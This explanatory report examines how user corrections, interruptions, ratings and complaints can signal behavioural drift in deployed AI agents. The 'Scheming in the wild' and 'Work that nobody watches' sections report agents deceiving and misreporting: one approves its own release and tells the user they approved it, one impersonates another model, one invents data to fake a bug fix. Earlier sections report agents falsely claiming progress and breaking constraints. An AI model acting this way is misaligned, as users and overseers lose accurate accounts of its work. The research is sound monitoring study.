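# User corrections and complaints as signals of behavioural change in deployed AI agents

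## What users' reactions can say about a change in an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as file editing or web search. Users react to agents constantly. They fix the output by hand, ask for another try, stop the agent halfway, press a thumbs-down button, write to the company, complain on Reddit, or cancel their subscription. The organisations that run agents collect many of these reactions, partly to learn whether an agent has begun to behave differently. This is reasonable because users see far more of an agent's work than any set of tests covers, but they also react for many reasons other than a change in the agent.

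### The agent and the software around it

A language model only turns text into more text, and it becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the user's working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. The user's reply may then rate the work without being asked to, as in Bolin's example, where the agent has just added an architecture diagram to a project and the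 user answers that it's not bad but lacks the bike shed.

The deployer of an agent is the organisation that runs it for users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. OpenAI trained the model behind Codex and also deploys it, while a bank that builds a support agent on another company's model is only a deployer. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and users always interact with the model through it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, makes a similar point about testing in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent's behaviour can therefore change without any change to its model.

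### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in how a deployed agent behaves on comparable tasks, whatever its cause. Researchers also use the word for temporary variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies it to differences between responses to the same prompt, which come from random sampling and the systems that serve the model. This ordinary variation is large for agents. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A user who sees no failures on Monday and two on Tuesday may therefore be using an agent that hasn't changed.

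*Agent Drift* (2026) uses "drift" in another sense, for degradation within one long interaction as old material fills the context window (the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once) and early errors feed later ones. If that happens to the same degree in every long session, the agent itself has not changed. In practice, the two kinds of drift are hard to separate. When a Codex conversation nearly fills the window, the harness has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex team found that performance fell with each compaction in a session and that a growing share of sessions used it. The typical session could therefore get worse even if the agent handled sessions of any given length just as before.

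Real drift has several sources. The most obvious is a new set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a deployer can swap in without changing the product's name. Faults in the serving system can also change a model's output while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 bug that put stray Thai characters in some of Claude's answers to English questions. Deployers also change instructions and settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that a lower default for how long the model reasons and, later, a cap on message length both made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

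The last source is any memory the agent keeps from one session to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. The paper measures this as the distance between two embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), one for the current memory and one for a trusted record of the facts. An agent can also store a poor way of doing a job and reinforce it with use. This sort of drift is hard for a deployer to see because it has no release date and each user's copy of the agent drifts differently.

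### Changes in the work and in the user

What looks like drift to users can come from outside the agent, for example when they give it different work. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated freelance price of the average session's work rose by 27%, though these estimates are coarse. Success rates also rose over the same months, so performance did not decline. But an agent whose skill had stayed constant would probably have failed more often on the new mix of work and drawn more corrections.

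The sample in a research dataset can also change over time. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, grew from 205 to 707 code repositories between April and September 2026, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Over the same period, its figure for coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. A reader cannot tell from the two efficiency figures alone how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from the changed sample.

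Complaints can also rise because people come to expect more. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The mean share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that drew many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

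Their account of a vote is simple. If a voter perceives the two answers as having quality *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>, and accepts nothing below a threshold *r*, the voter rejects both when

max(*q*<sub>a</sub>, *q*<sub>b</sub>) < *r*.

With the models fixed, rejections can rise because *r* rises, voters look harder and spot more flaws, prompts get harder, or the servers malfunction. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language and difficulty of prompts and checked dated versions and open-weight models separately, and the rise remained. Individual voters also rejected answers more often over time. Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so people went on preferring the same answers but became less willing to accept either.

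The data stop in August 2024, after a period in which better models arrived every few months. The log identifies voters only by network address and doesn't include the text of prompts, so the controls could have missed some shift towards harder questions. The result is still a serious problem for anyone counting complaints, because a thumbs-down is an absolute verdict, made without a second answer for comparison, and absolute verdicts are the ones that changed. Ratings may well fall even if a deployer changes nothing. They can also fail to reflect improvement. Across the whole site, the "both are bad" share was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had become much stronger.

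### What each reaction records

Some reactions are explicit feedback, in which the user states a judgement, such as a rating or a written report. Others are implicit feedback, from which someone else has to infer the judgement.

An edit is the most precise implicit signal, since comparing the file before and after shows exactly which lines the user changed, but it does not show why. The user may have fixed a mistake, renamed a variable to suit their taste, or built the next feature on top of good code. Regeneration, where the user asks for a fresh answer to the same request, may mean that the first answer was bad. It may also mean that the user wanted two versions to choose from, since answers vary from run to run.

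An interruption can signal dissatisfaction, and *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) treated it that way when users cut off a voice assistant's response. Interruptions of coding agents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users whose requirements had changed. Experienced users also interrupt more than newcomers, apparently because they let the agent run without approving each step and intervene when needed. Interruptions can therefore increase as users gain experience, even if the agent hasn't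 changed.

Cancellation is the costliest user reaction for the deployer but among the least informative, because people also leave over the price, for a rival product or when a project ends. Smaller departures can still be informative in aggregate. Tibo describes how the Codex team modelled hourly user retention against software version, server cluster, hardware and other features of the requests. The result gave some support to a separate test finding that certain older hardware performed slightly worse. Who gives up also matters. Anthropic found that novices abandoned 19% of the Claude Code sessions that hit trouble, while other users abandoned 5–7%.

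A thumbs-down is at least an explicit judgement by the user. But Anthropic notes that such feedback is sparse, comes from self-selected users, skews towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Users may also give a thumbs-down because a refusal or a usage limit annoyed them.

A written report can supply the missing explanation. Claude Code and Codex both have a command for sending one, and a 2025 upgrade to the Codex command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it. A user's report can be accurate and still suggest the wrong cause. Codex users reported that tasks were taking much longer, but Tibo's team found that response delays had become shorter over time. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

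Public posts can reach the deployer without a feedback button and often include a worked example, but they mix reactions to the agent's behaviour with people's other feelings about the company. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025 and classed 38% as negative and 20% as positive. Posts about xAI's Grok-3 were largely about the company's identity and politics, while those about DeepSeek-R1 praised the engineering but complained of censorship and poor access. The share of posts about Anthropic that were negative fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, despite the serving faults of August and September 2025, so public mood can improve over a long period that includes weeks when the product was broken.

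### Feedback inside the conversation

Users give much of their feedback in their next message to the agent rather than through a feedback form. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such remarks into five categories that later researchers have adopted. One of the three read 300 conversations with chat models, kept 223 after filtering, and found 101 cases of feedback.

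| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Error with correction | Points out a mistake and says how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
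| Praise | Confirms or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The examples given for rephrasing and for correction are worded almost identically, which suggests that feedback is hard to sort into these categories. Praise is rare and less reliable than it looks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found users praising a model for complying with an improper request. In one of the paper's two datasets, the prompts that led to negative feedback were slightly worse than average, so some of the fault lay with the prompts.

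Pushback is the usual term for a message that corrects a coding agent, rejects its work or reports that it failed, but definitions vary. *SWE-chat* counts a message as a correction when the user provides missing information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, excludes messages that supply information the agent could not have had. It also excludes requests for an explanation, unless the question casts doubt on a choice the agent made. Two deployers could apply these rules to the same logs and report different rates of pushback, so a deployer who changes the rule midway might mistake its effect for a change in the agent. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) groups rephrasings and corrections as "misalignment" between user and agent, and adds that the label does not mean either party is wrong.

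### From a change to its cause

Several steps separate a change in an agent's behaviour from the engineers who might fix it. Somebody notices the change and reacts in a way the deployer can see. The deployer collects the reaction and counts it with others, the count rises far enough to raise an alarm, and somebody finds the cause. The signal can be lost at any step, and reactions unrelated to the agent can be mixed in with it.

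A little arithmetic shows the trouble with the middle of the route. Suppose a deployer serves *N* sessions a week. The base rate *b* is the number of reports per session when nothing has changed. A new fault strikes a share *f* of sessions, and the reporting rate *r* is the share of faults that lead a user to send a report. The deployer should then expect about

*N*(*b* + *f r*)

reports. Take a million sessions and a base rate of one report per thousand, which gives 1,000 reports in a normal week. A fault in 1% of sessions with a reporting rate of 2% adds 200. These numbers are invented, but the same 200 would arrive if nothing broke and users merely grew pickier, so that the base rate went from 1.0 to 1.2 per thousand. The total is identical in both cases.

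Noticing a change, describing it and finding its cause are thus separate tasks, and the Codex investigation of autumn 2025 involved all three. Public complaints had grown around the launch of a new model in September, and they prompted the search, since the team's own use and headline metrics showed nothing wrong. Some users reported specifically that the model switched languages mid-sentence, and one English explanation ended in Korean. Users could not have got much further than describing the problem. The engineers traced the switching to a bug in constrained sampling, a method that restricts the model's next piece of text so that the output fits a required format, and estimated that it affected under 0.25% of sessions. For the wider complaint that Codex had got worse, Tibo reports no single large fault, only a combination of smaller ones and shifts in behaviour that new features had partly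 encouraged.

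## How often users correct, interrupt and rate agents when nothing is known to be wrong

Measured base rates depend heavily on which reaction is counted. In one measurement, developers pushed back in nearly half of their prompts to a coding agent. In another, developers at Google rated 0.6% of their turns with an AI assistant. To notice a change, a deployer has to know the usual level of its own signal and how much it varies while the agent stays the same.

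### Corrections in open-source coding

*SWE-chat* collects sessions from developers who work in public repositories and have installed a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool saves each transcript to a separate branch of the repository and links it to the code the developer then committed (saved to the project's permanent history). It also marks which committed lines came from the agent and which from the human. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from 589 users. About 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own repository.

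In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it). The pushback rates are approximate, because a small language model classified each prompt using the conversation before it, and it agreed with human labels in 79 of 100 test cases. Users pushed back in 74% of prompts about an application's visible interface, and more often in requests to write code than in requests to explain or test it.

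These figures changed as the collection grew. In the first release, in April 2026, pushback occurred in 41% of turns and interruptions in 5%. By September pushback had risen by about five percentage points, which looks like a decline in the agents, even though the share of agent-written code that users kept had risen by fifteen points. Within the September release, however, the rates of pushback and interruption stayed roughly level from January onwards. The difference between the releases is therefore probably due to the sample, which had more than tripled, or to the labelling.

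Those level months include the weeks in spring 2026 when changed settings made Claude Code worse, as Anthropic later acknowledged, so this baseline is not entirely free of faults. The lack of movement also suggests that a real fault can leave an average over all sessions nearly unchanged.

In the same logs, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit. Users deleted almost 30% and overwrote under 3% by hand. Agents rewrote about 8%, typically after the user had pushed back. When these developers disliked some code, they mostly deleted it or told the agent to redo it, so overwriting by hand, the most precise of the implicit signals, was rare. A manual check of 100 deletions found that in 92 cases the deleted code never reappeared in the committed code in any form.

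The survival figure is probably too high for agent use as a whole. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, there is no commit, and the session never enters the collection.

### Counting only the agent's departures

A method that flags nearly half of all prompts must be picking up much besides faults. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate cases where the agent departed from what the developer asked for or evidently meant. They combined 14,789 sessions exported by a tool called SpecStory with 5,785 from the first release of *SWE-chat*. The 20,574 sessions came from 1,639 repositories and date from September 2024 to April 2026. About three in five were in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest were in command-line tools such as Claude Code.

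The team had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. The model wrote a record for every breakdown that the developer's own messages revealed, with quotations and turn numbers as evidence. Many of the 29,896 records were wrong. Some described problems the developer had never complained about, and others listed work as skipped only because it didn't appear in the log. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept only 16,118 records, or 54%. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

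The wording of the second pass strongly affected the results. When the team removed its descriptions of known errors and kept only the core criterion in one test, the share of records that survived rose from 56% to 74%. Of the 30 additional records that the team checked by hand, 27 were false. A deployer using the shorter instructions would have recorded about a third more problems in the same logs.

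With the full instructions, sessions in editors contained 0.132 episodes of trouble per user turn, and sessions in command-line tools contained 0.051. More than two-thirds of the command-line sessions came from the first release of *SWE-chat*, which reported pushback on 41% of turns. The two research teams therefore reported rates that differ by a factor of about eight for largely the same conversations.

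Much of the difference between the two counts comes from their definitions. Tang and colleagues sometimes counted several complaining messages as one episode. They also required evidence that the agent had departed from an instruction or intention, and preferred missing a case to including a doubtful one. *SWE-chat* instructs its classifier to record a correction even when the user changes the requirements halfway, for instance by deciding to skip the tests after all.

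The difference between editors and command-line tools is also hard to interpret. Developers in editors work with the agent step by step, whereas those on the command line tend to delegate larger pieces of work. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so Tang and colleagues don't claim that the interface causes the difference. Whatever the cause, if many of a deployer's customers moved from an editor to the command line, the overall rate could drop sharply without any improvement in the agent.

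Trouble also persists within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 0.519 chance of containing one, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. The same kinds of trouble tended to recur, especially malformed commands and tool calls, which appeared in the next session about four times as often as expected by chance. A natural explanation is that something stays the same between sessions, such as an unusual computer setup or a demanding developer. Each project therefore has roughly its own base rate, and a few difficult projects can produce a run of complaints, which complicates the statistics of any alarm.

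### A falling rate with a changing mix

The number of episodes per user turn fell from February 2025 to April 2026, but violations of explicit constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of them. One such constraint was an instruction to mark tasks as done only after the developer had approved them. In one false report, a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature was complete, and the agent confirmed that all ten tasks were in place. The developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column.

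The table gives each kind's share of all episodes and the direction of its trend. An episode can belong to more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of trouble | Editors | Command line | Share over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 32.3% | 49.5% | Rising |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% | Falling |
| Misreported its own progress | 20.4% | 26.7% | Rising |
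| Wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% | Falling |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12.8% | 9.3% | Falling |
| Did more than asked | 11.5% | 7.8% | Falling |
| Issued malformed commands | 2.1% | 4.3% | No clear trend |

A problem can account for a growing share of episodes without becoming more common. If the overall rate halves from 12 episodes per hundred turns to 6, while broken constraints grow from a third of episodes to half, developers see three broken constraints per hundred turns instead of four.

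Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code, which is easier to test, more than obeying a developer's rules or reporting honestly. If so, agents would have improved unevenly. But the data can't separate this effect from those of several other changes that happened at the same time.

The most obvious explanation is the move to the command line, since those sessions are concentrated in the later months. The fitted trend is a fall of about 0.12 episodes per turn over the fifteen months. At the average rates given above, a complete switch from editors to command-line tools would by itself lower the rate by 0.08. The switch was not complete, so it can't explain the whole decline, but it could explain much of it. It would also raise the shares of broken constraints and false progress reports, because both are more common on the command line.

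To check this, the team estimated the trend in each share separately for each setting. The share of broken constraints rose in both settings, and both increases were statistically significant, so that trend doesn't depend on the move between settings. The share of false progress reports also rose in both, but neither increase was significant, so the evidence for that trend is weaker. The share of misread requests fell in the combined data but rose slightly within each setting, though not significantly. A move of sessions towards the setting where misreadings are less common would produce this reversal.

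Splitting the data by setting doesn't rule out other explanations for these trends. New models came out throughout the period, and SpecStory doesn't record which one a developer used. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses, leaving too few from other models for a useful comparison. The people and tasks probably changed too, since the data come from whoever was using these logging tools in a given month. Recorded problems would also fall if more developers fixed small bugs in the editor themselves, because those fixes don't appear in the conversation. The growing share of broken constraints is the best supported of these trends, but it comes from a changing mix of agents and users, so it could occur without any one agent's behaviour drifting.

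### Interruptions and experience

Experienced users interrupt agents more often than newer users do, by enough to change the base rate of interruptions. In Anthropic's study of autonomy in Claude Code, users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Newer users used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

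Anthropic mentions other possible reasons why experienced users interrupt more, besides this change in how they supervise the agent. They may take on harder tasks, and people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so new users start out supervising it through approvals and don't need to interrupt.

This matters for growing products such as Claude Code, whose number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose that existing users interrupt in 9% of turns, and that newcomers, who interrupt in 5%, then arrive and account for half of all turns. The overall rate would fall from 9% to 7%, a drop of more than a fifth, even though no individual user's behaviour had changed. Some months later, as the newcomers gained experience, the rate would rise again, which might look like a decline in quality.

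Published figures for the same product don't always agree. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* found the opposite, with Claude Code asking a question in about 3% of turns, possibly because it counts only uses of a dedicated question tool and misses questions asked in ordinary replies. The two groups of users also differ. A deployer can avoid some of these discrepancies by comparing users only with others of similar experience and keeping the counting rule fixed.

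### Ratings and requests for another try

Published rates for thumbs ratings are scarce, partly because calculating a rate requires the number of unrated answers as well as the number of ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports both for an assistant built into Cider, Google's internal code editor. The sample was 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests between March and May 2025. They produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them (0.6%), or roughly one rating for every two developers in nine weeks. About 2% of conversations received a rating.

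A language model classified the tone of developers' follow-up messages as negative in about 7% of turns and positive in 1%. Conversations with a negative tone lasted around ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. Long conversations give users more chances to complain, and users who are struggling have longer conversations, so the complaint rate per conversation can change differently from the rate per turn. A deployer that switched from one measure to the other would create an apparent change in complaints.

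People give far more feedback when asked for it. In a trial of an agent for analysing patients' genetic data, reported in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants were asked to submit feedback on each analysis they completed. They sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations, and every participant sent at least two for every three conversations. An analysis could span several conversations, so the share of analyses that received feedback may have been higher. This suggests that the 0.6% rate at Google had little to do with a lack of opinions. A deployer who starts prompting users for ratings therefore has to measure a new base rate.

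The balance between praise and complaint varies by product. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Anthropic's consumer site Claude.ai, reports that 79.8% of 563,612 thumbs ratings were positive, but not how many conversations users left unrated. For ChatGPT, eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis in which positive follow-up messages were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025. The ratio was seven to one in conversations about self-expression and lowest for multimedia and technical help. For a coding assistant at Google, negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. General chatbots and coding assistants evidently need different baselines, and different kinds of conversation on the same chatbot may need them too.

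Users can also change which conversations they rate. Software development made up a declining share of rated Claude.ai conversations over the period that *Who's in Charge?* covers. Better models might explain the decline, but so might a change in what users chose to rate.

None of these studies reports how often users regenerate responses. Nam and colleagues mention a high regeneration rate only as a possible sign of struggle for later research to examine. Users of coding agents usually ask for another try in an ordinary message, and the instructions for *SWE-chat*'s classifier treat a message such as "same error, try again" as a failure report. Its pushback rate therefore includes these requests, but readers can't tell from the rate what share they make up.

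### Steering and checking

*SWE-chat* suggests that sessions with frequent pushback do not usually fail. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. That figure is too favourable because abandoned sessions are missing, but even a generous allowance for them would not make failure the normal outcome. The most common type of user kept the same goal throughout and gave precise corrections to how the agent carried it out.

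The timing of interruptions also supports this. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes any files. This step makes up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before the interruption in 14.7% of interrupted turns. These users redirected the agent before it wrote any code, when changing course wastes the least work, so their interruptions are a sign that the planning step is useful.

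Some correction is also unavoidable because people rarely specify everything in advance. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked whether a page could be paginated (split into numbered pages). The agent made a reasonable guess about this unclear request and had the page load more content as the user scrolled, but the developer then had to ask how to reach the next page. Ambiguous or incomplete instructions contributed to about 15% of all episodes in their data, even after the filtering.

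Users also correct agents because of how the two divide the work. In Anthropic's study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user who looks at each result before deciding what to build next will send many messages that redirect the agent. Anthropic's classifier used a tendency to correct Claude as one sign that a user was an expert. Sessions with users rated intermediate or better ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. More correction can therefore accompany better results, although the study doesn't show that the corrections caused the success.

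A low correction rate does not prove that an agent's work is good. *SWE-chat* distinguishes collaborative sessions, where the human and the agent both write part of the committed code, from "vibe coding", where the agent writes more than 99% of it. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% in collaborative ones, but an automated security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the vibe-coded commits (0.47, compared with 0.15 in the collaborative ones). Users probably kept more of the vibe-coded lines because they examined them less closely, though differences between the projects could also contribute.

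Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Such a shift would raise the share of code that survives even if the agents wrote the same code as before. More automatic approval could similarly reduce corrections without any change in the agents' behaviour, since people can't object to actions they never looked at.

A falling correction rate is easier to interpret when the deployer also measures results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures suggest that the agent needed less help. Without the success rate, the drop in interventions could have meant that staff had stopped checking the agent's work.

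## Who reports a fault, and which faults go unreported

A deployer can know its normal level of complaints and still misread a change in it. If every report describes a real fault, the expected number of reports is

reports = interactions × fault rate × reporting rate.

The fault rate is the share of interactions in which the agent goes wrong, and the reporting rate is the share of those faults that users report. The deployer can divide the number of reports by the number of interactions to get the product of the two rates, but it can't work out either rate from reports alone.

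Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a week and goes wrong in 2% of them, or 20,000. Users report 0.5% of these faults, so the deployer receives 100 reports. The deployer then makes the report button more obvious, and the reporting rate rises to 1%. This doubles the number of reports to 200, although the agent goes wrong as often as before. The deployer would also have received 200 reports if it had left the button alone and the fault rate had doubled to 4%.

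To tell these cases apart, the deployer has to measure one of the rates without relying on users. It could check 2,000 random sessions. It should find about 40 faulty sessions if the fault rate is 2% and about 80 if it is 4%, a much larger difference than chance would normally produce. The audit's accuracy depends on the checker, though, who may miss the same faults that users miss.

The reporting rate also varies by kind of fault. For example, if crashes hit 1,000 sessions a week and users report 5% of them, the deployer receives 50 reports. If subtly wrong answers appear in 30,000 sessions that week and users report one in 2,000, it receives 15. If both faults doubled, the crashes would add 50 reports and the wrong answers only 15. A deployer that watched the total would react to the crashes and probably overlook the wrong answers.

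### What has to happen before a user reports

A user reports a fault only after noticing it, blaming the agent for it, deciding that a report is worth the trouble and finding somewhere to send it. If 20% of affected users notice the fault, half of those blame the agent, a tenth of those think a report is worthwhile and half of those find the report button, the reporting rate is 0.5%. In the example above, the more obvious button let everyone who wanted to report do so, which doubled the rate.

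Users can blame the wrong party, sometimes because the agent misleads them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects posts on X showing AI systems misbehaving. In one, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then told the user that they had approved it. In another, an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi model failed to start Claude Opus as asked and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. If the user had complained during those hours, they would have blamed Anthropic's model instead of Moonshot's.

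Even a user who blames the right agent may not report the fault. Asking the agent for a correction often takes less time than describing the fault to the company, and it gets the work done. Users may also not complain about a fault that pleases them, as when a 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter them.

Finally, users may have no working way to report a fault. Developers who work under confidentiality rules may be unable to share a transcript at all. One user on X spent months sending corrections to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, through the chatbot Grok. The user presumably believed the corrections were reaching Grokipedia, since Grok supplied ticket numbers and promised review within 48–72 hours, but Grok had no review queue to send them to.

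### Failures that users don't mention

Conversation logs give some idea of how often users let a failure pass. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They come from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats without identifying details. The study excludes immediate refusals and conversations labelled as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

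Three language models tagged each turn with signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a repeated request by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and judged whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed more often when they worked from the tags (94% of cases) than when they worked from the transcripts (86%). Two models can still make the same mistakes, and neither could ask the users what they had wanted.

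Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in 12% the user reacted. The other 9% were mixed, with the user objecting to one failure and letting another pass. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for complaints and corrections would catch just 12% of failures. But such a monitor would also flag the mixed conversations, so 21% is a fairer figure for the share of failed conversations it would catch.

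A user who doesn't complain may still have noticed the failure. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the conversation ends with the user's need unmet. Some of those users must have seen that the answer was bad and left. Also, 63% of all conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which the user could have complained. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. That figure is probably more useful for agents, whose users tend to stay and send further instructions.

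Two other common patterns are harder for a user to catch. In one, the AI states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In the other, the AI gives a plausible answer to a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. No users saw the new answers, so none could have objected. The test is good evidence that newer models fail less on old prompts, but it can't show whether people have become better or worse at noticing the failures that remain.

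Failures are also more visible in some kinds of work than in others. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where broken code exposes a mistake and users are often experts. Creative writing was more closely associated with answers that missed the user's goal without any visible sign of failure, so users probably report a smaller share of faults there.

### Work that nobody watches

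A chatbot's user at least reads the answer, but an agent working in the background may take hundreds of steps that nobody reads. The user may see only the agent's final summary. If that summary wrongly reports success, the user has little reason to look further.

Several of the posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected describe agents that misled users about their work. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved files to disk when it had only kept them in its context window. It confirmed this twice when the user asked, and the material was lost when the conversation was compacted. Another coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug in a dashboard, then invented data to make the fix appear to work. We know about these cases only because the users eventually found out. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list of such cases, includes five in which the agent's steps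 could have fooled the user even on closer review, though routine monitoring could have caught all five.

Delegation also delays reports. A user whose agent deletes a folder may not complain until they need it three weeks later, by which time the deployer may have released a new version. If the deployer counts reports by arrival date, it will attribute the fault to the new version. Counting by session date avoids that mistake, but the most recent weeks will always look better than they were, because users haven't yet reported some of the faults from those weeks.

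### What drug safety can teach

Under-reporting is best studied in medicine, where doctors and patients report suspected side effects to regulators, mostly voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed a comparison between the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection and those that reached a reporting system. Across these studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%.

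The variation between studies is just as important. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98% of side effects unreported, which means that 2% to 18% were reported. If two health systems at the ends of that range had the same number of side effects, one would receive nine times as many reports as the other.

Most serious drug reactions went unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. The median was 95% in hospital studies of serious reactions, and 85% in studies of particular drugs paired with particular serious reactions. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that users will report an agent's worst faults.

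The reasons people don't report problems are also familiar from medicine. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found under-reporting strongly related to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, describes a review of 21 studies of patients, many of whom didn't know about the reporting system or found it confusing. Patients' reasons for reporting included a wish to protect others from the same experience.

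Publicity can affect every step towards a report at once. Patients who read a news story about a side effect learn what to look for, which drug to suspect and why it matters, and they may also learn where to report it. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting. A popular post about an agent deleting files could likewise prompt other users to check their own folders and report what they find. Those reports may be accurate, but the deployer would be wrong to treat the increase as proof that the agent now deletes more files than before.

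The 94% figure itself doesn't apply to AI agents. Agent faults are probably harder to notice than side effects, because a side effect happens in the patient's own body, while a wrong answer may have no effect that the user can see. A tablet also keeps the same composition for years while reports about it accumulate, but a deployer may change an agent several times in a month. However, a deployer can have logs of the sessions that nobody complained about, whereas a drug regulator can't review what happened to every patient who took a drug and reported nothing.

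### Heavy users, pile-ons and false reports

When so few users report faults, a small group can greatly change the number of reports. In the earlier example, 20,000 faults produced only 100 reports. If an angry forum thread persuades 100 of the users who stayed silent to write in, the number of reports doubles, even though all the reports are honest and the agent hasn't changed.

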